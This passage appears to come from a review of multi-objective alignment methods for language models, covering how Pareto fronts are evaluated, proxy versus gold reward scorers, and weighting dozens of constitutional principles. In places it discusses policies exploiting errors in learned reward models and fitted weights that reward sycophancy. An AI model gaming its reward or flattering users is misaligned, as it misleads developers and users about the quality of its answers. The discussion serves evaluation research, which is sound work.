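The scorer still recognises bad format as well as before, despite the low figure. The figure fell because training removed nearly all the badly formatted answers. The remaining failures were wrong answers in good format, which a format scorer can't and shouldn't tell apart from successes. A developer who retrained the scorer because of the low figure would be doing so needlessly, and on data with almost no examples of bad format. In tests on heart recordings, Cieślak and Łubiński found that such retraining made the scorer worse on answers from other models, and that keeping examples of the original failures prevented this.

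### How were the main experiments judged?

The table sets out the design of some of the main experiments behind the earlier sections.

| Experiment | Scorer in training | Scorer in evaluation | KL distance | Independent or human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups, summaries | Two reward models | The same two | Same penalty, not matched | None in the main plots |
| MODPO, safety with artificial labels | Models trained on labels from two existing reward models | The two models that made the labels | Reported | Separate gold scorers, no humans |
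| MODPO, question answering | Comparisons and reward models | The same reward models | Reported, similar for both methods | None |
| Panacea, reinforcement learning | Two reward models | The same two | Not matched | None in the main comparison |
| LambdaMix, safety | A reward model and a cost model | Reward and cost models from the same developers | Same penalty, distance not reported | None |
| LambdaMix, maths | Fixed rules | The same rules | Same penalty, distance not reported | Known correct answers |
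| SURF, summaries | Two reward models | The same two | Same penalty, scores with and without it | None |

Most of the fronts therefore show how well a method raises a given set of proxy rewards. This helps answer questions about optimization, such as whether averaging parameters can match separate training, but it is weak evidence that users would prefer the model's answers.

Panacea's DPO results don't rely on a reward model, because they measure accuracy on recorded comparisons. But a model can rank existing responses correctly and still write poor ones, so this accuracy doesn't measure the quality of the model's own answers.

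SURF's lead over evenly spaced weights does not seem to come from moving further from the reference policy. If it did, penalizing that distance should have reduced the lead, but in the figures from Jiang and colleagues, the lead in hypervolume is 0.24 without the KL penalty in the scores and 0.27 with it. However, the claim about even spacing still concerns proxy rewards, and equal steps in a proxy need not be equal steps in quality, especially after the gold reward has peaked.

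LambdaMix's safety results are the most vulnerable to errors in the learned reward models. Its scores changed far more than those of the other conditioned models, which suggests that it also moved further from the original model, but Karouzos and Aletras give no KL distances to check this. The maths results are better evidence because they were scored by fixed rules, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain LambdaMix's lead on the Qwen models. The rules are still imperfect, since any valid JSON value passes the JSON format test, but a wrong number can't pass as a correct answer.

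The rewriting task is closer to the safety task. The same 8-billion-parameter language model judged privacy in both training and evaluation. Karouzos and Aletras say its scores do not show that the rewritten text prevents someone from inferring personal attributes.

MODPO's test with artificial labels has the strongest design in the table for comparing trade-offs between learned rewards. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, exploiting an error in a trained proxy would not have raised the evaluation score. MODPO's good results in that test are therefore more convincing than its larger lead on question answering, where the evaluation used the same scorers as training.

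### What would a clean comparison need?

A fair comparison needs a gold scorer that the language models are not trained against. Developers can use a large reward model to label comparisons, train smaller proxies on the labels, and plot each method's front in gold scores. For every choice of weights, they should save several stages of training and report the gold reward, the proxy reward and the KL distance at each stage. They can then use separate prompts to choose the best stopping point for each method. Otherwise one method may beat another only because one of them was trained for too long or too short a time.

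The fronts should also come from several training runs, with the same prompts for every method and the reference point for hypervolume fixed in advance. Reporting answer length at each point would expose the simplest flaw that reward models can share, a preference for longer answers. The reward models need a fixed test set that still contains the failures they are supposed to detect.

It matters which independent scorer does the judging, as an example from image generation shows. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image generator on one reward, CLIP, and followed three others:

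| Reward model | Accuracy in predicting human preferences | Change after 200 steps | Change after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (used in training) | 60% | +3.4% | +7.3% |
| ICT | 88% | +0.3% | +6.2% |
| HPS | 73% | −0.1% | −2.8% |
| HP | 88% | −0.1% | −4.4% |

ICT and HP predict human preferences about equally well, but by the end of training their scores supported different conclusions about whether it had helped. A researcher who used only ICT as the independent judge would have missed the problem. An early check would also have missed it, because all three changed little in the first 200 steps.

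Every average reward can improve even when few individual outputs improve on all of the rewards. Ba and colleagues therefore report the *joint domination rate*, the share of outputs that beat the baseline's output on every reward. For their method it was 48% with two rewards and 17% with four. The same measure would suit language models whose users need every response to be good.

Even a good gold model only approximates human preferences. Gao and colleagues point out that their design leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want, including cases where human labellers choose an answer that only looks right. Evaluations therefore need some human judgement. Ba and colleagues included human comparisons, and their method won nearly 80% of them.

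Among the language-model experiments in the table, MODPO's test with artificial labels comes closest to this standard. Zhou and colleagues used separate gold scorers and reported KL distances, but they had no human judges and selected the plotted points using the same scores they reported.

A basic human check can compare two methods at just three points on the front, the two ends and the middle. With 400 comparisons at each point, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so the check would detect a true win rate of 55% a little more than half the time. This would take 1,200 comparisons for each objective, which is few compared with the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

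## What changes when two objectives become dozens?

Most published fronts have two axes, but the documents companies write to guide their models contain many more than two principles. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced *constitutional AI*, in which a language model compares responses using a written list of principles called a constitution. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied an early Anthropic constitution of 58 principles. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) broke Anthropic's newer constitution for Claude into 329 criteria.

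### Counting the weights

If weights change in steps of 1/H, then choosing weights for m objectives means sharing out H equal units among them. The number of ways to do this is

C(H + m − 1, m − 1) = (H + m − 1)! / (H! · (m − 1)!)

| Objectives | Step | Possible choices of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 715 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 92,378 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 40,920 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 635,745,396 |

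At MODPO's figure of four GPU hours per model for the safety task, training 40,920 models would take almost 19 years on one GPU. That grid is still very coarse. Its step of 0.25 divides the total weight into four units, so at least 26 of the 30 objectives get no weight in any given model. The largest step that allows equal weights for all 30 objectives is 1/30, which gives a grid of about 5.9 × 10¹⁶ points.

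A conditioned policy needs only one training run, but that run must cover a representative range of weights. If developers draw the weights uniformly, the probability that one of m objectives gets more than half the total weight is m/2^(m−1). This probability is 1 for two objectives (ignoring exact ties), 2% for ten, and about one in 18 million for thirty. Training would therefore hardly ever include weights for a user who cares mostly about one objective, so developers would have to add them deliberately.

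### Almost nothing dominates anything

Suppose two policies are equally likely to be ahead on each objective, and the objectives are independent. With m objectives, the first policy then dominates the second with probability 2^(−m), which is 25% for two objectives and less than one in a billion for thirty. Among 100 such policies, about five would be on the Pareto front with two objectives, and at least 90 with ten. Being on the front is therefore very weak evidence of a policy's quality when there are many objectives. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Few for Many* that having many objectives also hampers gradient methods such as MGDA, because a single step seldom improves all of them.

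PAMA still takes little compute as objectives are added, as He and Maghsudi stress. But it rewards only responses that are better than expected on every objective, and with thirty independent objectives, such responses would be about as rare as domination.

Measurement error makes domination even rarer. If a new model is truly better than the old one on every objective by one standard error of the measured difference, and the errors are independent, the chance that it scores higher on all of them is 71% with two objectives and 0.6% with thirty.

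Real principles are correlated, which helps a great deal. If the differences between two policies' scores are normally distributed, and every pair of objectives has a correlation of 0.5, the probability that one policy dominates the other in a given direction is exactly 1/(m + 1):

| Objectives | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 3% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
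| 30 | 0.0000001% | 3% |

By this measure, thirty correlated objectives behave like about five independent ones, since 2⁻⁵ is also about 3%.

Dozens of objectives can't all conflict strongly with each other. With m objectives, the average correlation over all pairs can't fall below −1/(m − 1), because the variance of the sum of the standardised scores would then be negative. This limit is −1 for two objectives but about −0.03 for thirty. Any strong conflicts must therefore involve particular pairs or groups, and a developer can look for those before trying to map the whole Pareto front.

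### How many principles are really different?

Kyrychenko and colleagues collected 185 principles from AI constitutions, public consultations and psychology. For each principle, they asked the language model Llama-3-8B to choose between two responses in 1,800 conversations, and recorded whether its choice matched the human preference. They drew a network that placed principles with similar patterns of matches close together. The principles fell into six groups, such as "ethics, freedoms, and rights".

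They also tested whether a shorter list would do. From Anthropic's 58 principles they kept 15 that were stable members of their group and not redundant. They fine-tuned one model on comparisons labelled with principles from the full list, and another on comparisons labelled with the short list:

| Test | Before training | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
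| Refusing harmless requests (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Resisting misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |

The short list did about as well as the full one or better. The evidence for exactly six groups is weaker, because the evaluator agreed with human choices only 57.8% of the time on average (guessing would give 50%), and another evaluator might group the principles differently.

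The trained models did less well in a separate test on the individual principles than on the safety benchmarks. Llama-3-8B compared each trained model's responses with the original model's, one principle at a time. The trained models won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression but fewer than 25% on ethical sensitivity. Averaged over all 58 principles, they won about 46%, so by this judge's comparisons they were slightly worse than the original.

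### Panacea with ten objectives

Zhong and colleagues tested Panacea, which inserts the objectives' weights into small matrices added to the model, with up to ten objectives. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer the same kind of instructions in ten styles: humorous, philosophical, sycophantic, helpful, concise, creative, formal, expert, pleasant and uplifting. They then trained Panacea to imitate the answers, with a separate supervised loss for each style. For comparison, they made rewarded soups from one specialist model per style.

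| Objectives | Choices of weights tested | Hypervolume, Panacea | Hypervolume, soups | Side of equal cube, Panacea | Side of equal cube, soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 56 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 715 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Hypervolumes in different dimensions aren't comparable. If a model gains 5% on every axis, its hypervolume rises by 10% with two objectives and by 63% with ten. Panacea's fall from 0.50 to 0.12 therefore doesn't mean that it got worse. Zhong and colleagues emphasise that its lead grows to an order of magnitude with ten objectives, but that comparison is also affected by the number of dimensions. The last two columns roughly correct for this by taking the m-th root, which gives the side of a cube with the same volume. On that scale, Panacea's lead is substantial throughout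 but no larger with ten objectives than with five.

The test settings were demanding because they concentrated the weight on a few styles. The ten-objective grid has a step of 0.25, so at least six styles always had no weight, and 505 of the 715 settings put at least half the weight on a single style. If the training weights were drawn uniformly, settings like these were rare in training. However, no test setting balanced all ten styles.

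The larger problem is that the objectives were losses on example texts, which measure something quite different from rewards. Let pᵢ(y|x) be the probability of response y in the examples for style i. The weighted sum of the average log-probabilities is

Σᵢ wᵢ · E_{pᵢ}[log π(y|x)] = E_{p_w}[log π(y|x)], where p_w = w₁p₁ + … + wₘpₘ

and it is highest when π equals the mixture p_w. With equal weights on humorous and formal, the ideal model therefore writes a humorous answer half the time and a formal one the other half. It has no reason to write an answer that is both.

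Such objectives also conflict very little. An ideal model that picks one of the ten styles at random for each answer gives every example at least a tenth of the probability that a specialist would give it. Its loss per answer is therefore at most log 10, or 2.3, higher than the specialist's, which is 0.023 per token in a 100-token answer. Ten rewards applied to the same answer can conflict much more. The experiment is good evidence that one network can learn to follow ten weights, but weak evidence that it could balance ten principles within a single response.

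### One preference model per principle

Williams's multi-objective reinforcement learning from AI feedback (MORLAIF) uses a separate preference model to reward each principle. Williams describes twelve principles but lists thirteen: helpfulness, ethicality, factuality, toxicity, sycophancy, empathy, relevance, context, bias, understandability, repetitiveness, detail and conciseness. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied the training judgements by comparing responses on one principle at a time, regardless of their other qualities.

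The baseline followed the usual constitutional method, which trains a single preference model on judgements made using principles drawn at random from a constitution. The divided version better predicted which response people had preferred. Built on GPT-2-medium, it was slightly more accurate than a single preference model based on Llama-2-7B, which has about twenty times as many parameters.

Williams also asked crowdworkers to chat with two versions of Llama-2-7B at once and choose the better response at each turn. Across 4,238 choices, they preferred the version trained with MORLAIF by a large margin. A version trained with preference models based on the much smaller GPT-2-medium did as well as the baseline. However, when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, the advantage shrank as models got larger, and Williams warns that it may be smaller still for the strongest models.

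A weighted sum of twelve rewards is itself a single reward, so the gain must come from how the reward was learned. "Which response is less repetitive?" is easier to answer than "Which response is better?", and the preference models were more accurate on such narrow questions. But all twelve were trained on the same judge's preferences, so they may share its flaws.

Williams did not trace a Pareto front, because each rule for combining the scores produced only one model. *QA-LIGN*, by Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), also keeps a separate reward component for each principle and computes it by asking specific questions about a response. Its main aims are transparency and adaptability.

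### Weights that depend on the prompt

Harmlessness matters more in a question about explosives than in a question about fractions. ArmoRM, the reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) presented in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore chooses new weights for every prompt. It works in three stages:

1. A linear layer on top of a frozen language model predicts 19 ratings of a response, such as correctness, safety and code style.
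2. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others, chosen so that the result no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset.
3. A small *gating network* reads the prompt and outputs non-negative weights that sum to one. ArmoRM's final score is the weighted sum of the adjusted ratings.

The ratings come from eight datasets, and most responses have ratings from only one, so training ignores the missing values. The gating network learns from ordinary comparisons, where the only label is which response was better.

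On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0 in 2024. An ordinary reward model with the same underlying network scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the changing weights, because ArmoRM also learned from additional data.

The 19 ratings also cover fewer than 19 distinct values. Five concern code, and only one concerns safety. Helpfulness appears twice because two datasets rated it by different rules. If a developer gave all 19 ratings equal weight, helpfulness would count double for that reason alone.

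Weights that depend on the prompt also complicate the Pareto front. Suppose that for a dangerous request, ArmoRM's weights favour giving up 0.6 of helpfulness to gain 0.3 of safety. For a maths problem, they favour keeping 0.2 of helpfulness over gaining 0.4 of safety. Reversing both choices would gain 0.4 of helpfulness and 0.1 of safety in total. A policy trained on ArmoRM's score is therefore dominated on average scores, even though it makes the trade-offs the developer wanted. Averaging counts a point of safety equally on every prompt, which is the assumption the gating network is meant to avoid.

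Researchers have trained language models on ArmoRM's 19 ratings, but only a few at a time. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained a billion-parameter model on pairs of equally weighted ratings. It measured the results on five ratings, including three not used in training.

### A constitution as a weighted sum

The experiment by Gaebler and colleagues comes closest to using a whole constitution. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the document into 329 criteria, each with its own scoring scale. When a principle can be violated in two ways, such as by giving feedback that is too harsh or too soft, each way has a separate criterion, so a higher score always means more of one behaviour.

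They dropped the criteria that rarely distinguished one response from another and kept 89. They then fitted a weighted sum of the scores on these criteria to rankings that a language model had made using the constitution as a guide. To change a model's behaviour, they adjusted a few weights, picked the response with the highest new total for each prompt, and fine-tuned the model on those responses. They did this with three models of 12 to 20 billion parameters.

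The adjustments worked as intended. A larger weight on fulfilling requests made all three models more helpful and more harmful, including on kinds of harmful request that the training had left out. Shifting weight from liberal to conservative arguments moved the models' political positions and had little effect on harmfulness. More weight on helpfulness also made some models' answers more liberal, so the effects weren't completely separate.

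These results suggest that a developer can change one part of a large weighted sum without disturbing the rest too much. They don't show the trade-offs among all 89 criteria, because the plotted curve covers only helpfulness and harmfulness, and most of the weights stayed fixed. Selecting from a fixed set of responses also gives less opportunity to exploit errors in the scores than reinforcement learning would.

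As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a Pareto front for a language model trained on rewards for more than ten written principles. Panacea's ten objectives were styles, MORLAIF produced single models instead of fronts, and Gaebler and colleagues varied only a few of their weights. Most recent work on fronts uses two or three objectives, including the October 2026 experiments by Lee and colleagues.

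### A few policies for many objectives

Lin, Liu and colleagues give up on covering the front. They look for a small set of K solutions such that every objective does well under at least one of them. Their rule, *Tchebycheff set scalarization*, extends Chebyshev scalarization to a set:

minimise over π₁, …, π_K: maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − max_k Jᵢ(π_k))

For each objective i, the inner maximum picks the policy that does best on it. The outer maximum then finds the objective with the largest remaining weighted shortfall. Lin, Liu and colleagues also replace both maxima with smooth approximations, for the same reasons as with ordinary Chebyshev scalarization. Smoothing also addresses a weakness of the original version, in which an optimal set can include poor policies that don't affect the result, because only the worst-served objective counts.

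They tested the rule on 128 randomly generated quadratic costs. The table gives the cost of the worst-served objective, averaged over 50 runs, so lower is better:

| Method | 5 solutions | 10 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums with random weights | 4.17 | 3.68 |
| Chebyshev with random weights | 3.56 | 2.69 |
| Tchebycheff set | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff set | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Five well-chosen solutions did far better than ten produced with random weights. The smooth method also had the lowest worst-case loss with 1,024 objectives. None of the tests involved language models.

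Whether the idea suits language models depends on what the objectives are. In the toy example, one policy that always gives A and another that always gives B solve the problem perfectly, since the first is fully helpful and the second fully harmless. But nobody wants to choose between an honest model and one that protects privacy, because a response usually has to follow all the principles at once. The method makes more sense if each objective measures how satisfied a different group of users is, because each group can then use the policy that suits it. Five policies might serve a hundred groups, with each group's objective combining all the principles.

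### Principles that seldom apply

A principle about medical advice is irrelevant to most conversations. Suppose it applies to 1% of prompts, and a response scores 0 if it breaks the principle and 1 otherwise. A model that always breaks the principle would then average only 0.01 less than one that always follows it. A test set of 300 prompts would contain about three relevant ones. Developers therefore need a separate set of prompts where the principle applies, and should report the score on those prompts alone.

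Selecting criteria by how much they vary has a similar effect. Gaebler and colleagues kept a criterion if, in at least one of their evaluations, its scores varied at least as much as those of a yes-or-no criterion that applies to 10% of responses. They also kept any criterion they wanted to adjust. This is a sensible way to reduce the amount of scoring, but it would drop a behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses, however serious that behaviour is.

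Under a weighted sum, the ideal policy for each prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt, so it stays the same however rarely a principle is relevant. Rarity matters because training and test sets contain few relevant examples. The number of principles does change the ideal policy, because the weights have to sum to one. Suppose that two responses differ by one point on a single principle and that beta is 0.1. With two equally weighted principles, the difference in reward is 0.5, and training multiplies the odds of the better response by e⁵, about 148. With thirty, the difference is 0.033 and the odds rise by a factor of only 1.4. If a developer adds principles without lowering beta or rescaling the rewards, each principle will have very little effect on the policy.

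A different approach is to check a response against the principles after the model has written it. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and Haque, 2026) has the model do this by reasoning explicitly about the principles, with no further training. It was particularly effective at reducing rare but significant violations. It needs no weights for the principles, although the model must still decide what to do when two of them conflict.

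### Limits and tradable goods

A developer would gladly trade away some principles, such as brevity, but others, such as not helping anyone build a weapon, are limits. Bao and colleagues object that in a weighted sum a high score on one objective can mask a severe violation of another. Such violations are easier to mask when the list is longer. With thirty equal weights and scores from 0 to 1, a response that breaks one limit completely still outscores a response that fully respects it if it scores 0.1 higher on each of eleven other principles. With two equal weights, only a full point on the other objective could make up for the violation.

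A large enough weight can protect a limit if the scores are bounded. If a limit has more than half the total weight, no combination of gains elsewhere can outweigh breaking it, provided that any violation lowers its score by the full point. With five limits, each would need more weight than all 25 tradable principles together, which leaves those principles less than a sixth of the total. The limits could still be traded against each other. If a partial violation lowers the score only a little, no fixed share of the weight is enough.

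Chebyshev scalarization, an alternative that optimizes the score on the worst principle, is sensitive to noise when there are many principles. If a response is equally good on thirty principles and each score has an independent, normally distributed error, the lowest score will on average be about two standard deviations too low, compared with about half a standard deviation for two principles. Irrelevant principles can also misdirect training. If a recipe gets a middling score for its treatment of political opponents because the principle doesn't apply, training may raise that score before any other.

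A minimum average score is not a true limit either, because a model can meet a minimum of 0.99 while completely breaking the rule in one of every hundred relevant conversations. Bao and colleagues recommend constraints or a strict order of priority for limits. Developers then have to decide which principles to treat as limits and what should happen when two limits conflict.

### Who sets thirty weights?

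Users find it hard to choose exact weights even for two objectives, and with thirty principles the average weight is only 0.033. An alternative is to infer the weights from a user's choices. If a weighted sum with weight vector w describes the user's preferences, then w·d is positive whenever the user prefers one response to another, where d is the preferred response's score vector minus the other's. Each choice therefore rules out some possible weights. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) takes a related approach, treating each past comparison as revealing a direction that the user prefers and combining these directions into a cone.

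A yes-or-no choice can at best halve the number of remaining possibilities. Identifying one of the 40,920 points on the coarse grid for thirty objectives takes at least 16 choices, and identifying one on the grid with steps of 1/30 takes at least 56. Real users need to make more choices, since their choices are inconsistent and often reveal little. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) describes such examples as "partial, ambiguous, and noisy", and adds that preferences change over time.

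Correlation between principles makes their weights harder to infer. If two principles always rise and fall together, a user's choices reveal only their combined weight. How that weight is split matters only on prompts where the two conflict. Asking users to weight a few groups of principles is simpler. Six groups weighted in steps of 0.1 give 3,003 possible weightings, but somebody still has to set the weights within each group.

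Developers can also fit default weights to existing judgements and let users adjust a few, but the defaults then inherit the faults of those judgements. When Williams fitted weights to human preferences, the principle against sycophancy got a negative weight because people had preferred the more sycophantic responses. Gaebler and colleagues found that the weights fitted to one model's rankings rewarded sycophancy, even though the constitution that guided the rankings discourages it. Because sycophancy had its own weight, they could see the error and correct it. When they penalised sycophancy strongly, all three of their models became much less likely to rate a text differently depending on whether the user said they liked it.
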